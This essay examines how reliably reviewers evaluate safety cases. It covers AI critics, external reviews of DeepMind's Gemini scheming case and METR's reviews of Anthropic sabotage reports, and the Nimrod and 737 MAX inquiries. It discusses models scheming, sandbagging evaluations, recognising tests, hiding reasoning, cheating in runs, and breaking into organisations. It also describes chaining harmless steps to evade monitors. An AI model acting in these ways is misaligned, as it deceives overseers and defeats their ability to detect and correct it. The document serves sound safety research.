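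That hit rate may overstate the models' ability, because the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models finished training, and a model may have been repeating what it had read. The rate also leaves out any valid objections that people missed and any bad objections that the model raised. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies have not shown that these tools work.

The figures on false alarms are better in mathematics because experts can establish which proofs are valid. Given 100 flawed proofs and 900 valid ones, GPT-5.5 would reject about 73 of the flawed proofs and 190 of the valid ones, at the error rates it showed on AdvancedMathBench. It would correctly identify the error in only about 55 of the 73 flawed proofs it rejected, so roughly four in five rejections would not lead a reader to a real mistake.

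A false alarm does less harm when the reviewer can check it easily. Gemini's mistake about the infusion pump takes a minute to expose because the supporting evidence is in the diagram, but an objection that the test tasks may not resemble real attacks could take an expert days to assess. A regulator could require an AI critic to cite a specific passage or log entry for each objection and sort the objections by how long they would take to check. The critic would still produce false alarms, but the reviewer could dismiss many of them quickly.

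Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims in a report from Hardens, a software verification project. He saw a danger of too many objections, because almost anything might be a defeater and a reviewer needs judgement about which ones are likely in the project at hand. He found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace actual thinking. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to.

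### Shared blind spots

An AI assistant may be worst at finding the flaws that an AI-written safety case contains. Suppose the same model drafts the case and later reviews it. Out of 100 possible flaws, it can never detect 20, and it detects each of the other 80 three-quarters of the time. It catches 60 while drafting and leaves 40 in the document. When it reviews the finished case, it catches 15 of those 40, or 38%. An equally capable assistant with unrelated blind spots would catch 24, or 60%. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A test on a random collection of flaws would not reveal the difference, because both assistants would score 60%.

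Using a different company's model would help only if it missed different problems. Bloomfield's results with two models give some hope that it would. Gemini listed doubts about the logic of the safety case itself and about how staff would configure the system, while ChatGPT raised the lack of version control and the possibility that the tools would create false confidence. Bloomfield thought the second model was useful as a second opinion.

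He also used the overlap between the lists to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total number of defeaters, which came to around 70 for a list of about 40. He called the figure not meaningful in itself. It is probably too low, because models trained on similar data tend to find the same defeaters, and more overlap makes the estimate smaller. Two models with identical blind spots would therefore make a badly incomplete list look complete.

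Disagreement between models doesn't prove useful variety either. The ratings in Yu and colleagues' study barely agreed, which could mean that the models noticed different flaws or that their ratings were noisy. Carro and colleagues' study provides better evidence because its questions had known answers, and judges on mixed panels gave up correct answers less often. Kirchner and colleagues' results also hint that a verifier too similar to the prover is easier to fool.

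The other safeguard is a human check, but its value depends on what the person does. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that engineers who search systematically for doubts may still miss relevant ones. Graydon and Lehman add that supervising an AI's output is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and nobody knows how well people do it. Someone who only approves or deletes the assistant's objections will catch some false alarms, but may not notice what the assistant missed.

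Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down their own objections before they see the assistant's. The regulator would then have one list that the AI had not influenced. If the assistant repeatedly missed a kind of flaw that reviewers found, the regulator could assign a person to check for it.

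## Outside reviews of real AI safety cases

In 2025 and 2026, outside experts published detailed reviews of safety arguments that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made about their own models. The reviews show what experienced people notice in a real case, how long they take, and which problems they can find only with the developer's help. They can't show what share of the flaws the experts caught, because nobody planted errors in the documents.

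### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumed that the model's goals might be bad and argued that the model still couldn't cause severe harm when people used it inside the company.

The argument depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to know, seek out and use relevant facts about oneself and one's surroundings. The tree below simplifies the argument as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents it.

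```
TOP CLAIM  The model could not cause severe harm in this
|          deployment, even if it was misaligned.
|
+-- HARM NEEDS BOTH  To cause severe harm, a misaligned model
|   |                needs top human-level stealth AND basic
|   |                situational awareness.
|   |
|   +-- People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe
|   |   harm, and oversight of the model will be as strong.
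|   |   evidence: "threat modelling and examples"
|   |
|   +-- Without basic situational awareness, a model cannot
|       cause severe harm.
|       evidence: "expert consensus"
|
+-- MODEL LACKS ONE  The model lacks top human-level stealth OR
    |                basic situational awareness.
    |
    +-- It does worse than people on five stealth tests.
    |
    +-- It does poorly on eleven situational-awareness tests.
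```

The argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether severe harm does require both, and whether poor test results show that the model lacks them.

### Four person-months of work

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias towards its own conclusion.

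| Step | What the reviewers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate first readings | Each person read the case alone and listed doubts | The case was incomplete |
| Scope | Asked what the case covers, for how long, and which decision it supports | DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" |
| System model | Mapped the deployed system as 11 components | The tests cover one component, the language model |
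| Risk pathways | Worked out routes to severe harm | Some routes need neither stealth nor situational awareness |
| Search for defeaters | Two people took one branch each, then criticised each other's work | 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already named |
| Weighing of evidence | Asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false | Weak support for the claims about deployment |
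| Counter-cases | Built arguments that the case fails | Three, about the tests, human oversight, and missing evidence on the company's own processes |

The system model shows why testing the language model alone can be misleading. A deployed model also has a prompt, a memory, tools, and software that strings its actions together. The prompt may supply some of the awareness the model lacks, because it can contain facts about the network that the model could never have worked out. The software may add some of the missing stealth by linking harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence, so that no single step sets off an alarm.

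One of the risk pathways requires no scheming, only a model that can write code. An engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service, a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and cloud systems that hospitals and airlines rely on go down. The top claim in DeepMind's paper covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, though DeepMind could answer that the paper is about scheming. Narrowing the claim to scheming would fix the mismatch, but accidents would then need another safety case.

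The reviewers also advised DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities instead of only one. This would give some protection if harm turned out not to require both. It would have been easy to show for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did poorly on both sets of tests, but a later model might pass one set and fail the other.

### Eleven tests that amount to about three

In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't complete a task unless it changes a configuration file. Because these nine are so similar, the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total.

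The difference can be large. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails such a test 95% of the time, and a model that has it but uses tools poorly fails 60% of the time. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, one failure raises the probability that the model lacks awareness to 61%, and nine independent failures raise it to 98%. But if the tests are so similar that a model that fails one will fail them all, the probability stays at 61% after nine failures. These numbers are invented. The reviewers chose not to publish their own estimates because they thought such figures were too subjective. They found that weighing the evidence this way made them examine it more carefully, but that the resulting estimates were not directly useful.

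The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. In a different test, models steered a person towards a bad decision without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against the claim.

They also objected that the model might have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). DeepMind had raised this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out. The objection is a problem for any argument that a model is unable to scheme, because a model that can scheme has a reason to appear unable to.

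DeepMind deserves credit for having already named half of the 20 defeaters, which made the reviewers' job easier. A developer that wanted to deceive the reviewers would have left those defeaters out. But DeepMind did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. It said only that it expected the case to hold in the near future.

### Did CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the premise?

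DeepMind's stealth requirement rests on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind infers that a model under similar oversight would have to be stealthier than nearly all of them to cause such harm. It described its evidence for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees.

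They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss of less than $500 million doesn't meet the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

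The CrowdStrike outage does count as severe harm, and it refutes the premise as worded, since the people who caused it were under ordinary oversight. But DeepMind's argument could survive on a narrower premise, that people who intend severe harm can't cause it without exceptional stealth. An accident is only indirect evidence against that. It shows that a single bad change can get past a company's controls, and a saboteur could try to pass off a deliberate change as the same kind of mistake. But the saboteur would still have to find a change that does enough damage and hide the intention behind it.

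DeepMind could also reply that the outage was not severe enough. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. Whether the counter-example works therefore depends on the definition of severe harm, which the safety case should have included.

The reviewers mention a better example in an appendix but don't discuss it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, well above the threshold, after a trader concealed huge unauthorised bets. He was presumably trying to make money rather than harm the bank, but his case is much closer to what DeepMind needed to rule out.

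A reviewer needs some knowledge of business history to find any of these examples, but no knowledge of AI. An official from another industry might have thought of them sooner than a machine-learning researcher.

### What the first reading caught

The most useful observation for regulators is in another appendix. Taken together, the reviewers' notes from their separate first readings already contained doubts about many of the problems they later worked out in detail. They could also see at that stage that the case was incomplete. They say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on these grounds and asked for the missing material before doing anything else.

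Rejecting a case can therefore take much less work than accepting one, because a single unanswered doubt is enough to reject it, while accepting it requires the reviewer to look for doubts everywhere and find none. A regulator could start with a few days of independent reading, return weak cases to the developer, and reserve the months of work for the rest. This would lead to more resubmissions, which carry the risks described earlier.

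The number of concerns each person could immediately identify was "clearly correlated" with experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance. This is rare direct evidence that expertise helps people find flaws in an AI safety case, but it comes from six people and the reviewers give no figures. They also combine three kinds of experience, so we can't tell which mattered most.

All six team members had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, although some had never worked on safety cases before, and all had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before the first reading. It is unknown how an official without that background would have done. The correlation suggests that the official would have done worse, but several of the faults, such as the undefined terms, were easy to see.

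The early doubts also make it hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped design the method, and no second team reviewed the case without it. The structured work did produce better-supported objections, but it also lost some. The reviewers later found significant points in their first notes that nobody had developed, such as DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between.

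DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers, apart from clarifying its top claim before the project and commenting on a late draft. The reviewers had only published material, so they often couldn't tell whether DeepMind hadn't done some work or just hadn't released it. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

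The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model. The model's public documentation cites the case, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the case as a deployment case, but if DeepMind meant it as research, the lack of a hazard log or a numerical risk target is hardly a fault. They describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise the case for being unusually explicit about its weaknesses.

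The review appeared in April 2026, too late to affect the original decision. DeepMind had published the case nearly a year earlier and expected it to apply only to immediate successors within four months.

### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access. It reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could weaken safety research or plant flaws in its successors' training data. METR also reviewed the part of a broader risk report that covers models that could automate research and development (R&D).

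| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Catastrophic risk from automated R&D is very low |
| Non-public access | Unredacted report, an internal review, test samples, written answers, interviews | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Further non-public material, some of it from an earlier review |
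| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did METR think the report supported it? | Yes, with reservations | Broadly, but several supporting claims were weak | No |

Anthropic released the first of these reports to practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The reports are less formal than a CAE tree, but they contain explicit claims, supporting evidence and conditions under which the conclusion applies, so reviewers face most of the same problems.

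### An error that only a question could reveal

Anthropic's first report relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If that is true, people and monitoring software can look for signs of sabotage in what the model writes while it works. The claim is weaker if training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may have learned to keep the intentions and stop writing about them.

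METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about how the company had trained this written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

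Even an expert could not have found this error by reading the report, because Anthropic itself did not know about it. METR needed enough expertise to see that the assumption mattered and enough access to get an answer. METR published the checklist, so a reviewer with much less expertise could ask the same question.

The exchange worked because Anthropic was honest. A deceptive developer could have repeated its first answer. METR tried to guard against this by asking Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers and to let METR interview staff who had not seen them. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4. METR has acknowledged that it took many answers on trust and that its process would not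 withstand a developer that tried to game it.

METR still had three significant objections to the final report:

- The model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in words.
- It might recognise alignment tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

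METR labeled an objection "significant" if it added real uncertainty to a claim but did not change the overall conclusion, and "critical" if it was serious enough to change that conclusion. METR did not label any objection critical in either of its sabotage reviews.

### The sixteen employees

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were more capable, and METR was less satisfied with the evidence that they were too weak to be dangerous. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought better tools and supporting software could enable the model to take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months.

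METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that this overstates the result. According to the documentation Anthropic published with the model, three participants had originally said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question the first time, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

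A reviewer with no knowledge of AI could have found this discrepancy by comparing two of Anthropic's own documents. It takes more expertise to explain why even a genuine 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence. The participants all work for one company, may share the same wrong impression of the model, and are guessing about something nobody has measured. METR thought such a survey would not reliably catch a dangerous new ability, and that it was still possible to build tests that would.

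METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's alignment tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this. It expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR found 19 runs in its own measurements in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

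Opus 4.6 scored worryingly high on one test of how well it could carry out a hidden task. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but slightly raised its estimate of how many other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

### Before and after the revisions

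METR received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and got a revised report on 3 March. It published a review of each version. Counting the objections in each review shows what changed.

| | Original report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Significant objections | 8 | 6 |
| Minor objections | 15 | 9 |
| "Our training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals" | Mostly agree | Agree |
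| "The model couldn't hide such goals from our tests" | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Overall conclusion | Agree | Agree |

Many of the objections that disappeared were about missing explanations. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic did not say why poisoned training data would struggle to compete with clean data, or what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. Most of the significant objections that remained called for new experiments, such as measuring how often the model recognises tests and whether this changes its behaviour. Missing evidence of this kind is much harder to supply during three weeks of correspondence than a missing explanation.

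A reader who sees only the final version can't tell how much the reviewer improved it. In October 2025, METR published only its last review, but it disclosed that an earlier draft had six significant and 17 minor objections, compared with three and nine in the published one. For Opus 4.6, it published both reviews in full and recommends that readers use the review of the original report (METR, 2026).

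That is the right choice for anyone judging the developer, because the next report will probably start out more like the original. Publishing both also gives some protection against cosmetic fixes, since readers can see which objections METR withdrew, though not always why. For example, METR dropped its objection that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals, but did not explain in its list of withdrawn objections whether new evidence or better wording had persuaded it.

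Anthropic could also veto publication of the March review. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared, but they would not have known what was wrong. METR says it wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive information but not block a review. Before publishing the March review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

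### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR (2026) was harsher in May about the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the section.

Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". A reviewer with access to the individual responses could spot that mistake by doing little more than counting. METR's largest objection to the reasoning was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up AI research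 before it can fully automate that research.

METR again published a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) repeats the verdict that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

Even a careful document review can miss weaknesses. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions hands-on testing at Anthropic in March 2026, which found weaknesses beyond those identified by document review.

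METR has also tried assessing risk without starting from a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's own analysis of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who works this way is less likely to overlook a hazard just because the developer did, but has to do much more of the work.

Outside review has not become routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report. The Trust had not requested one when Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time. For its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would give the unredacted text to some external reviewers and ask them to comment on the redactions.

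### What METR's agreement proves

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, partly for reasons that were not in the reports. In October 2025 it drew on its experience with earlier models. In March 2026 it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. In May it cited its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

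METR's agreement therefore shows that well-informed experts with their own evidence thought the risk was low, but not that Anthropic's argument alone would have justified that conclusion. Buhl and colleagues propose treating a system as unsafe until a convincing case shows otherwise. By that standard, the May review amounts to a rejection of the safety case, even though METR believed the system was safe in this respect.

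A regulator could easily misread such a review. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is accurate, but a regulator that took it as approval of the argument might let the developer reuse that argument for the next model. That model might be able to do what Opus 4.6 couldn't, and a staff survey might again fail to reveal it.

The evidence from public use also arrives too late to support a decision to release. It is better evidence about what a model can do than about rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research, and a 90% chance that users would discover this ability within a few weeks if it existed. If nobody reports it in that time, the chance that the model has it falls to about 1%. But a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would get through its first four weeks without one more than 99.9% of the time, so four weeks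 without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about that risk. The lack of reports could also be misleading if the model hides its abilities.

The three agreements also don't show how METR would perform on a false conclusion. If all three of Anthropic's conclusions were true, a reviewer who approved everything would have agreed with them too. METR's objections, several of which Anthropic accepted and acted on, are better evidence of its skill. The May review also shows that METR is willing to call a case inadequate even when it agrees with the conclusion.

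The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 don't test the conclusions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.6, because they involved other models. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

The break-ins do bear on two broader claims. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said that any model it trained by its standard methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals, which plausibly covers Opus 4.7. Breaking into a real organisation during a badly configured hacking test is not good evidence of such goals, because the model may have been trying to complete the test. The break-ins are stronger evidence against DeepMind's assumption that oversight will stop any model without exceptional stealth. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case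 had described an agent escaping from a poorly isolated test as one route to severe harm, although a break-in is only an early step on that route.

### Convincing an expert and convincing an auditor

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that it is harder to make a safety case that others can audit than to gather evidence that would convince an expert. An engineer who has watched a model fail at hundreds of long projects may be right that it can't run a research programme. To turn that judgement into a safety case, the engineer would have to say which failures matter and show that they are typical and that better tools wouldn't fix them.

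METR's May review is a partial example. METR had enough evidence to be convinced, but Anthropic's report did not contain enough to convince anyone who lacked that evidence. Yet the evidence that persuaded METR was not especially hard to write down. It was largely test results and the absence of certain public reports, and some of it didn't exist when Anthropic wrote its case. Timing and a poor survey contributed to the gap between the report and what METR knew, as did the difficulty Greenblatt describes.

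His argument is bad news for reviewers with limited expertise, because they need the version that is harder to produce. If they insist on it, they will reject some systems that experts rightly consider safe. If they accept an expert's word instead, they have to judge the expert's independence and track record, and experts have hardly any track record on catastrophic risks. Experts can also be confidently wrong about what a model can do. The five Anthropic employees were, since either their first answers or their second must have been mistaken.

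A regulator could narrow the gap by asking experts who accept a conclusion to list the evidence that persuaded them and say what would change their minds. The developer could then add that evidence to the safety case, where other reviewers could check it.

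## Inquiries into failed reviews in other industries

Nobody yet knows whether the conclusions METR agreed with are true. In older industries, some approved safety arguments have turned out to be false, and official inquiries have worked out how reviewers came to accept them. Two well-documented examples are the British safety case for the Nimrod, a military reconnaissance aircraft, and the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

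### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

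Three organisations shared the work between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both open and unclassified. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

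Anyone who opened BAE's reports could have seen that some hazards were still open, and an open hazard is much like an unresolved defeater. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and didn't read the reports carefully. The team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

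Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet with a 1 in 30 chance of a fatal fire each year has a 36% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The risk had also changed. British Aerospace fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, the air force flew the fleet harder from the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

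The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew the most about how the aircraft were flown and maintained. They had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. It also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators had to infer the physical cause from photographs and recordings. Even if they were wrong about where the fuel came from, QinetiQ still approved a safety case it hadn't read.

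### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an existing aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted it an amended certificate on 8 March 2017, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In American certification, the manufacturer submits documents to show that the aircraft meets detailed rules, rather than a safety case in the British sense. But the FAA still had to judge an argument by people who knew the aircraft better than it did.

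Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly told it that the aircraft was about to stall, DW reported. The FAA (2022) later listed three safety issues with the software:

- it relied on one sensor
- it could reset and repeat its command
- its "trim authority", meaning how far it could move the tail surface that controls pitch

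The FAA had delegated part of the review to Boeing, letting some Boeing employees approve design changes on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that these specialists had "inadequate awareness" of the MCAS software. AIN (2019) reported that the FAA's involvement was too limited for it to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify the software.

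*House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, in Plane & Pilot, reports that committee staff concluded Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the staff report, but the findings of the panel that the FAA itself commissioned also point to serious gaps in what the FAA knew. According to the panel, Boeing altered MCAS during development and communicated key changes poorly, and the documents it submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). A reviewer could therefore accept the sensor and the nose-down command separately, without considering what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered the command repeatedly.

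Boeing also expected pilots to deal with a malfunction of MCAS, software they had never heard of. The committee's staff criticised "faulty assumptions about pilot response times", Business Jet Traveler reported. An official who knew nothing about software could have asked Boeing to put pilots in a simulator without telling them about MCAS, trigger the fault and time their response. But the official would first have needed to know what MCAS could do and that pilots didn't know about it.

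### What a more expert reviewer would have fixed

The table sorts the failures by what the reviewers lacked. "Will" means willingness to do the review properly and act on its findings.

| Failure | What was missing | Would more expertise have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read | Will | No |
| The ministry accepted a case full of open hazards | Will, and probably time | No, careful reading was enough |
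| The ministry classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable" | Knowledge, time and will | Probably, if the expert had examined the bay |
| The ministry's team finished the safety case and signed it off | Independence | No |
| The FAA assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS | Knowledge and time | Yes, in part |
| Boeing withheld information about MCAS | Access | Only if the expert knew what to ask for |
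| Boeing's documents split MCAS into fragments | Access and knowledge | Probably, because an expert could have demanded an analysis of the whole |
| Boeing employees reviewed Boeing's work under pressure | Independence | No |
| Nobody corrected the assumption about pilots | Knowledge and access | Yes, if the expert knew that pilots hadn't been told |

Reviewers' expertise would have mattered much more for the MAX than for the Nimrod. An engineer who understood MCAS would very likely have objected to its reliance on one sensor. For the Nimrod, QinetiQ was presumably chosen for its expertise, but that didn't help because its staff didn't read the reports. QinetiQ was also formally independent of BAE, yet Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", so a regulator can't assume that an outside firm will be critical.

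Some of the causes are hard to separate. The ministry was going through deep cuts and constant reorganisation during these years, and a team with more staff might have read the reports, though Haddon-Cave held individuals responsible as well as the organisation. The same is true of the MAX, since specialists may know too little about a system because they lack training or because nobody told them about it.

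Inquiries are also a biased sample because they usually follow accidents. We don't know how many safe aircraft had safety cases that left 40% of their hazards open. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod and space shuttle Columbia losses, including budget cuts, outsourcing and a "can do" attitude. Many organisations that haven't had a disaster would probably match much of that list.

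Investigators also know which flaw mattered. After the fire, H73 was the obvious entry to examine, but in 2004 it was one of many open hazards. Hindsight is less of a problem for the finding that QinetiQ hadn't read the reports, since that was a failure whichever hazard caused the accident. Neither case gives a false acceptance rate. Calculating one would require counting all the flawed safety cases that reviewers approved without an accident, and all the ones they rejected.

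### Should a reviewer try to prove the system unsafe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. She wanted reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave similarly found that the people writing military safety cases argued that a platform was safe instead of examining how hazards might make it unsafe, and tended to give the answer the customer wanted. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the Nimrod case's writers searched for old design documents when they should have done new analysis.

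Leveson's remedy would have helped with the Nimrod, because a reviewer trying to show that the aircraft was dangerous would have started with the open hazards. It would also produce more mistaken objections, but that is acceptable when the alternative is an adviser who asks nothing. Her criticism is less convincing as a reason to abandon safety cases altogether, because the FAA approved the MAX without one and the aircraft's designers still made untested assumptions that suited their conclusion.

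Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. He wanted to involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*), but Feakins and colleagues report that it later rejected risk cases.

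Kelly also listed seven traps for safety cases. One is an "imbalance of skills", where an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge it. Another is the "illusion of pictures", where an elaborate colour diagram of the argument makes both its creators and its readers overconfident. These traps largely match Leveson's worries, but Kelly treats them as avoidable mistakes.

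Habli and colleagues similarly say that the main strength of a safety case is the way of thinking behind it, and that without it the work can become mere paperwork. They are probably right, but this defence is hard to test, because no accident can count against the method if every failed safety case is blamed on misuse.

The warnings were also available before the Nimrod failure. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began publishing its findings in 2001, heard that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. BAE started work on the Nimrod safety case that year. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has since included that case's shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. In *How Reliable Is My Safety Case?*, Murphy, Gilbert and Lewis, who work in or advise the nuclear industry, call safety cases essential for controlling major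 hazards but cite Nimrod as a reason to ask how far to trust them.

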